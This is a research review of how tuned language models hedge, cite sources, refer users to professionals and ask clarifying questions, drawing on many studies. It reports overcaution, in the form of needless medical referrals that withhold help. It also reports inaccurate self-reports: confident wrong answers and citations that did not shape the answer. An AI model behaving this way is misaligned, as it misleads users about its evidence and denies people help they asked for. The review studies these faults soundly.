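The reward model's bias probably came from people, but their preference was weak. In the public datasets behind the model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters didn't favour emphasis. The reward model's scores show a much larger gap, but they come from short replies about capitals, whereas the raters judged longer texts on many subjects.

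Plain statements matter because readers take them as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's replies to hard questions about capital cities, without the answers. The participants could rely on the system or choose to look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time both when the reply began with an expression of certainty and when it was a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

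Further experiments tested how misleading wording affects people. Three new groups of 25 people each played 50 rounds, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When hedges always marked wrong answers and emphatic phrases always marked right ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

For another group, the system gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, even though the system's wording was reliable again by then. Players who instead saw five hedged right answers did worse at first, choosing correctly 66% of the time, but recovered to 98%. The emphatic wrong answers therefore hurt players' choices for longer than the hedged right ones did. The groups were small and made up of people in the United States playing a trivia game, so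 the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary use.

Models still hedge on some questions after RLHF. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedge words in Llama 2 models' answers to questions including some with no possible answer, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, and similar ones that do have answers. The RLHF models used far more hedge words on the unanswerable questions. Hedging also separated the two kinds of question better in the RLHF model than in the base model, scoring 0.75 against 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. A threshold on the number of hedge words caught about half of the unanswerable questions while wrongly flagging 10% of the others.

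On ordinary questions, the RLHF models' hedges were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average score of only 0.53. A measure of how much the meaning of repeated answers varied scored 0.85 on trivia questions, so the models' probabilities still held much of the missing information. RLHF seems to have trained these models to hedge when a question looks unanswerable, but not when they are likely to be wrong. This helps reconcile the findings of Tomani and colleagues with those of Zhou and colleagues, who used exam questions that all had a correct answer.

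### Do newer models behave the same way?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration error also rises after tuning in newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both released in 2025. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this rise as a general effect of current post-training and attributes it partly to tests that reward guessing. The evidence that wording changes at the preference stage is older. It comes mainly from one family of OpenAI models, whose training data isn't public, and from a reward model of the same period. Developers have since changed their training methods, so the finding about wording may not apply to their current assistants.

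*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports large differences between developers in an experiment where leading models had to name the author of a text and state their confidence. Anthropic's Claude models understated their confidence. Only 0.3% of answers from Claude Fable 5.2, and 0.4% from Claude Opus 5.5, named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1% of its answers, and its average confidence was 43% although it was right only 5% of the time.

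*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a similar split on a task about writers' ages. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better than chance. The other three models performed at about chance, yet reported average confidence between 73% and 88%.

These results rule out the idea that post-training must leave a model overconfident. They don't show which stage made the difference, because they come from tests of finished models only. They also concern the confidence percentage a model gives when asked, and a model that gives a suitably low one might still answer an ordinary question without hedging.

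### What self-contained answers could explain

The probabilities become too high in steps, first in SFT, then in preference training and reinforcement learning. The chat template adds to the problem when people use the model. The preference for emphatic phrases over hedges appears later than SFT, during preference training, at least in the GPT-3 family. If trimmed SFT answers were the main cause of that preference, the SFT model should have shown it too.

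Missing references also don't explain the rise in probabilities very well. In the earlier espresso example, a model that imitates the forum members perfectly but can't identify the user's machine gives "Vinegar is fine" a probability of 70%. If it always chooses that answer, it will be right 70% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but its reply expresses no doubt. Leaving references out of training answers should therefore produce the mismatch that DeVilling describes, in which a model makes unqualified statements even though its probabilities are well calibrated.

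The damage to the probabilities more likely comes from other features of SFT, such as training on facts the model doesn't know. This can happen whether or not an answer names a source.

The explanation is more promising for plain statements. *LIMA*, for example, filtered out answers written in the first person, which left its model little practice in expressing personal doubt. Zhou and colleagues compared the balance between hedges and emphatic phrases across training stages, so their results don't show when plain statements became the norm. SFT on trimmed answers could have made them the norm, and preference training would then have been unlikely to change that, since the reward model scored plain statements highest.

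## How often do assistants name their sources, and can they do so when asked?

An assistant can name its source without hedging. For example, "The manual rules out vinegar" tells the reader what to check. How often assistants do this depends largely on whether they have searched the web. In *AI News Audit* (2026), Bridgman and Owen of McGill University tested assistants with and without web search on questions about Canadian news.

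### Answers from memory

Bridgman and Owen first collected 2,267 prominent news stories from January 2024 to February 2026. They turned each headline into a question that named no news outlet, such as why Rachel Notley had stepped down as leader of Alberta's New Democrats. They put the questions to eight models, a cheaper one and a flagship from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Web search was off, so the models could use only what they had learned in training.

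When the event came before a model's training cutoff, 74% of the answers showed at least some knowledge of it. Of those answers, 92% mentioned no source. An answer counted as mentioning a source if it named an outlet, suggested one to check or even referred vaguely to "Canadian media".

The audit also gives a lower figure of 82% for all answers about events before the cutoff, including those where the model didn't know the story. Together, the two figures imply that the models mentioned a source in about 8% of answers when they knew something about the story and in nearly half when they didn't.

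Most of these mentions were suggestions about where to look. Across all the questions, the models recommended an outlet 6,845 times but named one as the source of a statement only 761 times. Claude models made 71% of the recommendations, typically at the end of a reply that didn't answer the question. Grok models made 95% of the attributions. Among the cheaper models, Grok attributed a statement to a source in 20% of its answers and Claude in less than 1%.

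A model answering from memory often can't identify where a fact came from, because pretraining keeps no record of which document supplied it. Notley's resignation would have appeared in many newspapers, on wire services and in Wikipedia, and Bridgman and Owen couldn't tell from the answers which of these a model had been trained on. If a model writes "according to CBC News", CBC News may have reported the story, but the model could be inferring that from what CBC News usually covers.

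A guessed source can also make a false answer more convincing. The cheaper ChatGPT model gave substantive answers to 72% of the questions about events after its cutoff, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. For example, one answer attributed Calgary's 2024 water crisis to flash flooding, when the cause was a burst water main, and adding the name of a newspaper would have made this answer more misleading.

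A model's inability to identify its sources can therefore explain why it doesn't name them, but not why it doesn't suggest where to look. A model doesn't need to know where it learned about Notley to recommend CBC News for Alberta politics. The Claude models in particular often recommended sources when they couldn't answer, so leaving out recommendations when they could answer looks like a habit. Imitating people would produce the same habit, because people are more likely to send a reader elsewhere when they don't know the answer. Trimmed forum answers could strengthen it, but so could any training data in which people who know the answer simply give it.

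The 92% may be inflated because the models had instructions to be concise, and naming a source takes extra words. But Bridgman and Owen also asked five of the questions in the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The ten answers were usually three to five times longer, and none named a Canadian outlet as its source.

A bigger problem is that the audit didn't include base models for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training made attribution rarer. Someone explaining Notley's resignation to a friend would rarely mention a newspaper either, so 92% may be normal for the text that models learn from.

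### Links and names

A model with search has its sources in the context, so it doesn't have to remember where a fact came from. For this part of the audit, Bridgman and Owen chose 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven Canadian outlets, and asked the four cheaper models about their subjects. In the default condition, they asked questions an ordinary user might ask, such as what was happening with suburban malls and condominiums around Toronto, and didn't request sources. Of the 560 answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

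These averages combine models that behaved in opposite ways. Gemini linked to Canadian news sites most often (69% of its answers) but named Canadian sources least often (2%). ChatGPT linked to the sites least often (29%) and named the sources most often (54%). Linking and naming are evidently separate behaviours, so a single cause that made models cite less would not produce this pattern.

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Those who don't click may never learn whose reporting an answer relies on unless the assistant names the source in the text.

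The audit's figures cover only Canadian news, so they understate how often the models cited any source. ChatGPT included a link in more than 90% of its answers, but many of those links led to Wikipedia, Reuters or American outlets.

Bridgman and Owen also found that models named the outlet that had published the chosen article only 1% to 16% of the time. This is a harsh test, because a model that used another outlet's version would not be expected to name the original one. In a small check of the consumer products, Claude gave facts from the Toronto Star's reporting on a cancelled condominium project but credited Toronto Life. This is bad for the Star, but a reader could still use the citation to check the answer.

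In the most favourable condition, the question named the outlet and ended with "Please cite your sources." The table compares the results with the default condition:

| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site by default | Linked when the question named the outlet and requested sources | Named the outlet when the question did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
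| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |

Bridgman and Owen conclude from the last column that the models can already name their sources and that leaving them out by default is a design choice. The column is weak evidence for this, because a user who asks about the Toronto Star's recent reporting has already supplied the name, so the model only has to repeat it.

The links are a better test of ability, because the user doesn't supply an address. Links doubled for ChatGPT and Grok but hardly changed for Claude and Gemini. Some of the increase could come from naming the outlet, which makes the right article easier to find, rather than from the request for sources. Bridgman and Owen also tried asking for citations with ordinary questions. They report a substantial improvement in all four models, but in the text they give exact rates only for the most favourable combination.

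If a model clearly cited sources more often when asked, that would show it is able to cite. The reason it cites less by default would still be uncertain, because a request can override either a habit learned in training or a product's standing instructions.

It's also unclear how well the link rates apply to stronger models. Bridgman and Owen say a pilot with 407 answers from flagship models found no significant differences, but they report a p-value below 0.001 for links to Canadian sites, which would normally indicate a significant difference.

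### What the product decides

Comparing search products on the same questions gives a better idea of how much design matters. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed about 14,000 answers from LMArena, a site where users put a question to two assistants and compare the replies. The answers date from March and April 2025 and came from 11 systems, all with search available. The team compared the pages listed in each system's search log with the pages cited in its answer:

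| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o seems to cite everything it reads, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs left out many of the pages it read but didn't cite. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from the logs, so either the logs were incomplete or the model was citing some pages from memory.

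A model can also be right to leave a page uncited, because it may open the page and find nothing useful there. Careful human writers also read more than they cite. The team, however, assumed that every page in a log was relevant.

Gemini's 92% probably reflects the product's design more than the model's habits. Strauss and colleagues counted only links and numbered references inside the answer, but Google's system also returns a separate list of sources. Bridgman and Owen counted that list, which helps explain why they found links to Canadian news sites in 69% of Gemini's answers. They also tested a newer Gemini model, which may account for some of the difference. If an app doesn't display the list, its users will almost never see Gemini cite a source.

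Strauss and colleagues also compared pairs of systems that had answered the same question. Each additional page visited brought between 0.19 and 0.45 more citations, depending on the system. They attribute this range to the design of the search process, including how much web text it passes to the model. Some of the systems ran on different models, so differences in training could explain part of the range.

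The answers for which the system visited no page are a better fit for the claim about training, because a model that has learned to answer from memory might skip a search even when one is available. However, some users wanted a story or help with a game, which may not require a search, and incomplete logs could omit searches that took place.

Products also differ in how well they cite. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (2025), journalists reviewed 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found significant problems in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%.

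Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, which the EBU (2025) press release attributes largely to poor sourcing. If a training practice common to all developers were the main cause of poor sourcing, the four assistants should have performed more alike. But developers may trim their training answers to different degrees, so the result doesn't rule out training as a cause.

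The broadcasters' results were slightly better than those of a BBC study eight months earlier, which had found significant problems in more than half of the answers. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual news survey were using chatbots for news.

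### When the user asks only for the source

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested only whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. In February 2025, researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

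The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. A model that had learned the format of web addresses but not the specific address would produce errors like these.

The tools also rarely expressed doubt. In 200 replies, ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times and never declined to answer. At least 119 of its wrong answers therefore carried no sign of doubt, and readers tend to rely on plain statements as much as on emphatic ones. The premium versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones, but also more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

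Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool might have had no access to the article. It should then have declined to answer. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, which shows that a product could do this. Gemini declined when an excerpt seemed political, giving a stock reply that suggested using Google Search, even if the publisher allowed its crawler. This looks like a rule Google set, and it shows how a product can make a model abstain and refer users elsewhere regardless of whether the model could answer.

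The test is almost two years old, included only one run of each query and used a task that few users would set. It still shows that tools can fail to identify a source even when the user asks for nothing else. But it can't show whether a failure came from a poor search or from a model misreporting good search results.

### Citing from documents already in hand

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tests whether models cite their sources when they don't have to search for them. Its benchmark, CiteControl, supplies about 20 documents with each question, along with instructions to cite by number and three worked examples. It scores citations only when the answer is correct, so that a wrong answer doesn't count as a failure to cite. The score is the share of the necessary documents that the model cites.

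When one document was enough, every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95%, even on yes-or-no questions, where the model couldn't find the right document by looking for the words of its answer. Current models can therefore cite a single supporting document almost perfectly when asked. If a user pastes in the espresso machine's manual and the answer doesn't mention it, the cause is probably a habit or a product decision.

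Scores fell when the answer depended on several documents. Suppose one document says that a machine's seals are made of natural rubber, and another says that vinegar damages natural rubber. A reader needs both to check the advice not to use vinegar in the machine, but a model may cite only the second because it mentions vinegar. Buchmann and Gurevych found that on questions requiring a chain of two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, models usually cited the paragraph that contained the answer but often omitted the earlier ones. GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models, cited 87% of the necessary paragraphs, while Llama-3.3-70B cited 49%.

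The benchmark also gives some evidence against Buchmann and Gurevych's expectation that models would cite less well when they had probably seen the relevant information in pretraining. On questions that required several Wikipedia paragraphs, models cited better in these cases. On single-document questions, the effect varied from model to model. But all the models were told to cite, so they might still be less likely to cite sources for familiar facts when not asked to.

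Some of the failures seem to occur because models don't report sources they have found. For six models, Buchmann and Gurevych also chose citations by measuring which passages received the most attention from selected attention heads. On two sets of longer documents, these citations supported at least five percentage points more of the models' statements than the citations the models wrote. The models' internal activity evidently contained information about sources that their written citations left out.

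A more demanding test is CiteVQA, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, built from 711 PDF documents averaging about 41 pages. Models see the pages as images. They have to answer a question and draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer. The main score gives credit only if both the answer and the evidence are good enough. These are the results for four of the 20 models:

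| Model | Average answer score | Right answer with adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first column is an average that gives partial credit, so the difference between the two columns isn't the share of right answers with bad evidence. A follow-up, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), defines a separate measure for that share. Still, the first three models answered about equally well, but their scores with evidence ranged from 17.5% to 76%.

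Ma and colleagues found that imprecisely drawn boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of the failures in any model. Wrong answers made up much of the rest, and citations of the wrong page or the wrong item on the right page made up 35% to 52%.

The model probably wasn't answering from memory either, because Ma and colleagues had removed questions that a strong model could answer without the documents. In many cases, it must have read the right passage and then pointed to another one. This is the clearest evidence of inability in any of these tests, but it concerns an unusual form of citation, and a model that draws its box in the wrong place might still be able to name the right section in words. The comparison may also favour Gemini, since they used another Gemini model to collect the evidence that counted as correct.

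### A source that supports the answer may not have shaped it

These tests all measure whether a citation points to the right source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) also examined citation faithfulness, which is whether the model used the source it cited.

In one example, a model receives one document that gives Germany's capital as Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The model might cite the first document because it got the answer there, or only because the document matches what the model had already memorized. It might also cite the second document only because it mentions Berlin.

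If a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, a reader can't tell whether the model got the answer from that document. This matters little to someone who only wants to check the fact, but it matters more to someone who judges an answer by the reputation of its source. A medical answer that cites a clinical guideline seems to follow the guideline, but the model may have based the advice on old forum posts and found a matching sentence in the guideline afterwards. Where the guideline has changed, the model might repeat the old advice.

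Wallat and colleagues tested for unfaithful citations in Command-R+, a model Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. They had it answer questions using five passages from Wikipedia, then copied a few words from each answer onto the end of another document and asked again. In one case, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, the model again named Weathers, but now cited the Nixon passage alongside two of the original ones.

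The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was about an unrelated subject, 57% when it was relevant to the question but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for a different statement. The 12% is the easiest to interpret, because a passage about Nixon can't support a claim about *Rocky*, while a passage about the film with the actor's name at the end might appear to. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with the Batman cartoon gave similar rates, so the lower figure isn't unique to Command-R+.

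These experiments show that a model can cite a passage because its words match the answer, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have learned about Weathers from one of the original passages and then also cited the Nixon passage because it contained Weathers's name. To find out whether a document influenced the answer, researchers would have to change the relevant fact in it and see whether the answer changed. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for faithfulness but didn't test it, because a full test would require a better understanding of the model's internal workings.

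Wallat and colleagues describe products that write the answer first and then search for documents to support it. These products' citations are unavoidably unfaithful, because the documents can't have influenced the answer.

Putting references back into training answers could have a similar effect. If the answers name manuals that aren't in the context, the model could learn to mention manuals whenever someone asks about a machine. That would make citations more frequent without making the model rely on a source.

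## How often do assistants send people elsewhere or ask before answering?

An assistant that has no source to cite can still tell the reader where to find the answer, or ask for the fact it lacks. On the vinegar question, it could answer "Check the manual" or "Which model do you have?" Most counts of such replies come from medicine, where it is easy to confuse a disclaimer with a referral. A disclaimer describes the assistant ("I am not a doctor"), while a referral tells the reader where to go ("See a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week").

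### Disclaimers have become rarer, but referrals haven't

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people often type into search engines. In early 2025 they tested 17 models released since 2022, asking each model every question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

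The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the later averages combine models from developers whose disclaimer rates differ widely. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers weren't well placed either. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines.

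Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so their result doesn't show that referrals declined. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues counted both referrals and disclaimers in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026). They wrote 19 short descriptions of mental health cases, each in three versions, as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking, and asked 41 models for recommendations. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer.

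The table gives the rates for an older and a newer model from each of four developers when the patient was asking:

| Model | Advised seeing a professional | Included a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 56% |
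| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |

In these pairs, disclaimers became less common, while almost all answers still included referrals. The Claude and Mistral models were exceptions because they rarely gave disclaimers in any version. The referral rates may also be somewhat too high, because the AI judge that counted referrals found them in 85% of answers in a sample where human coders found them in 74%.

Referrals also depended on who seemed to be asking. They appeared in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, but in 66% of answers to clinicians describing the same cases.

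These rates are hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to send people elsewhere. But training could still make models less likely to refer people to specific sources. "See a doctor" names no particular source, and nothing in it would trigger a filter like LIMA's, so a model could keep saying it but stop saying things like "the rinsing steps are in the manual". The nearest count outside medicine comes from the Canadian news audit, where models suggested an outlet mostly when they couldn't answer.

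### Is the referral the right one?

A high referral rate isn't necessarily good. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) had a doctor and a psychologist grade the urgency of 227 real questions from online consultation sites. They then scored four models' answers on a five-point scale: no disclaimer, disclaimer only, conditional referral ("if it gets worse, see a doctor"), outright referral, and urgent referral.

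The models gave urgent referrals more often for the most serious cases. But 97% of answers advised seeing a professional, although the raters had judged that a third of the questions could be handled at first with self-care or online advice. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 gave an outright or urgent referral in 88% or 89% of their answers. Even if all their other answers were to low-urgency questions, each model must have given such a referral for more than 60% of those low-urgency questions, when a conditional referral would often have been enough.

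The evidence from real conversations is less reassuring. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated roughly one in five as high-risk. One of the researchers read the 128 high-risk conversations in a sample of 400 and found that in 56 of them, ChatGPT omitted a needed referral or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. That is 14% of the sample, not counting any missing referrals in conversations that the judge rated as safe.

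Several differences could explain why referrals are missing here but almost never in the tests. The test questions describe a medical problem and ask for advice, while real users may mention a symptom in passing during a long chat. The donated conversations also go back to December 2022, but age alone doesn't explain the problem, because the share of high-risk conversations rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and answer more, but they can't determine the cause from their data.

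### Asking what the user means

People in conversation check that they understand each other. Linguists call this grounding, a different sense of the word from basing an answer on documents. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counted three kinds of grounding act: clarifying questions ("Do you mean the steam wand?"), follow-up questions that seek more information, and brief acknowledgments such as "I see".

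"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" compares messages written by language models with human ones, using transcripts of people teaching, giving emotional support and asking for donations. At each turn of the teacher, supporter or fundraiser, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act, such as asking a clarifying question or acknowledging what the other person said.

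To find out where the gap came from, they also trained Mistral 7B, an open base model, first with SFT and then with DPO. The table shows how often each kind of act appeared in the emotional support conversations:

| Who wrote the message | Follow-up question | Acknowledgment | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporter | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to use grounding acts | 42.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
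| Mistral after SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

DPO lowered the rate of follow-up questions but raised the rate of acknowledgments. Clarifying questions were too rare to show a clear change. The stronger result is that the model's timing matched people's less well as DPO continued, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts. Shaikh and colleagues measured this by comparing the turns where the model and people used each act, after allowing for chance. More SFT had no detectable effect on the match. In a separate set of Llama models, preference training reduced the rate of grounding acts by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the method.

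SFT may still have made the model ask fewer questions. The team compared ten points within one SFT run, so they would have missed any change from the base model that happened before the first point. Only 11.8% of examples in UltraChat, the SFT dataset, had a question anywhere in the assistant's messages, and a model that matches its examples will learn to ask about that rarely. The preference data then discouraged questions further, since they appeared in 13.8% of preferred answers and 18.4% of rejected ones.

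This fits a version of the claim in which the training data omits the exchange before the answer. If a forum member asks "Which machine?" and someone else answers after the owner replies, a dataset that keeps only the first question and the best answer loses the clarifying question and the reply. But the preference data would push a model toward answering without asking first even if the SFT examples kept that exchange.

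Telling GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts made it ask follow-up questions far more often than the human supporters did. The timing of its follow-up questions improved but still matched the supporters' timing poorly, and its few clarifying questions came at the wrong moments.

### Real chats

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI models, from Bing Chat and a public collection called WildChat. The assistants asked for or gave clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. Users also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants.

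Comparing the models with users exaggerates the models' failings, because the person who wants something has more to clarify. A fairer comparison is with people who play the assistant. In a third dataset, where crowdworkers took both parts, the human assistants, like the models, clarified in 2% of their turns. However, their users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as they did. The human assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 5% of turns, compared with 45% for the models. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 3% of their turns with human assistants, compared with 18% with the models.

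The models don't seem to ask unusually few clarifying questions, but they do seem to compensate for uncertainty by writing more, as self-contained answers also do. A long answer may include what the user needed, but the user has to search for it.

Shaikh and colleagues built a test called Rifts from 1,740 opening messages in the WildChat logs. Some of the messages need no question in return. For the others, a program trained on the logs predicted that the user would later have to clarify, correct or add something, so the test expects the assistant to ask a question. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered without asking in 96% of the cases that needed no question and asked one in 2% of the cases that did.

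That 2% probably makes assistants look worse than they are. The messages that supposedly need clarification include "What causes tailbone pain?", which an assistant could reasonably answer with a list of common causes before asking anything. Others, such as computer code with no request attached, can't be answered as they stand.

### Answering too soon

The harm from answering too early is easier to measure when a question has a right answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that normally arrive in one message and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the right answer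 is five.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average scores were 39% lower when the model received the task in pieces over several messages than when it received everything at once. Rewording didn't cause the drop, because models still reached 95% of their normal score when the same pieces were listed in a single message. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest.

For coding and mathematics, Laban and Hayashi also sorted the conversations by when the model first tried to give a full answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models that answered early had more chances to try again, but they tended to keep their first assumptions and build on them. This comparison doesn't prove that waiting caused the better scores, since the models chose when to answer and may have waited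 more often on easier problems. In the other four task types, models usually tried to answer straight away.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation. It argues that the models were able to solve the task but misread what the users wanted, and that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, though a real person might have. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intentions explicit recovered much of the lost performance. This is a good reason not to treat 39% as the loss in ordinary use. The assumptions are still a fault, because a model that is unsure what the user wants can ask.

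Newer tests still find the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured drops of at least 31% on mathematics problems, then recovered most of the loss with a training method. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), letting models reason first raised their overall scores by 7 to 14 points, depending on the model family, but helped least when they should have held off acting. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 did best on that test.

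### What developers reward

Developers have started to measure these skills directly, at least in medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, consists of health conversations with scoring rules written by physicians. According to *Medmarks* (2026), one of HealthBench's seven themes tests whether a model notices missing key information and asks for it, and another tests whether it recognizes emergencies. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that sending someone to emergency care unnecessarily also counts as a mistake.

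That rule matters because most of the conversations in the emergency theme don't describe a clear emergency. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) sorted 453 of them by the physicians' majority verdict into 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 cases that depended on further facts. A model that sent everyone to hospital at once would be wrong in 69% of them. In the 180 uncertain cases, a good answer either asks for the missing fact or explains which symptoms would make the case urgent.

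Overall HealthBench scores have risen quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later model o3. These scores also cover accuracy, completeness and communication, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better questions or referrals.

Scores for individual themes can also mislead. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, at 62.0% on the emergency theme and 35.2% on the theme about missing context. But it counted only points for accuracy and completeness, so the 35.2% doesn't measure how often the summaries asked for context.

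According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the model should recognize when it needs more context, explain uncertainty "without overstating confidence" and help people understand when to seek care. More than 260 physicians review sample answers, and their comments become scoring rules. OpenAI also had physicians write answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, missed referrals and failed to ask for needed context less often than older models or the physician writers did.

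Here the company was assessing its own product on qualities it had been working to improve. A related product did much worse in an outside test. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health assistant, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Both results can be true because they concern different products and cases.

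Guidance of this kind also makes it harder to trace referrals back to SFT answers. If a developer pays physicians to define when a model should refer, the referral rate for medical questions will reflect the physicians' judgment more than the habits of forum members. Any habit learned from trimmed answers should be easier to see in questions about espresso machines, which get no such guidance.

The written rules, too, favour questions only in some situations. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants that deal with patients, marks a model down for making suggestions before it understands the patient's situation, with two exceptions. In clear emergencies, such as chest pain or signs of a stroke, the model should send the patient for help immediately. The other exception is for simple administrative requests, such as booking an appointment, if the patient has no serious risk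 factors.

### When a referral withholds help

The main argument against frequent referral is that many people ask an assistant because they can't easily ask anyone else. Reis and colleagues cite a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to use systems like ChatGPT for medical advice. Telling them to see a doctor helps little if the nearest clinic is a day's journey away or costs more than they can pay. Where clinics are within reach, needless referrals take up appointments that other patients need.

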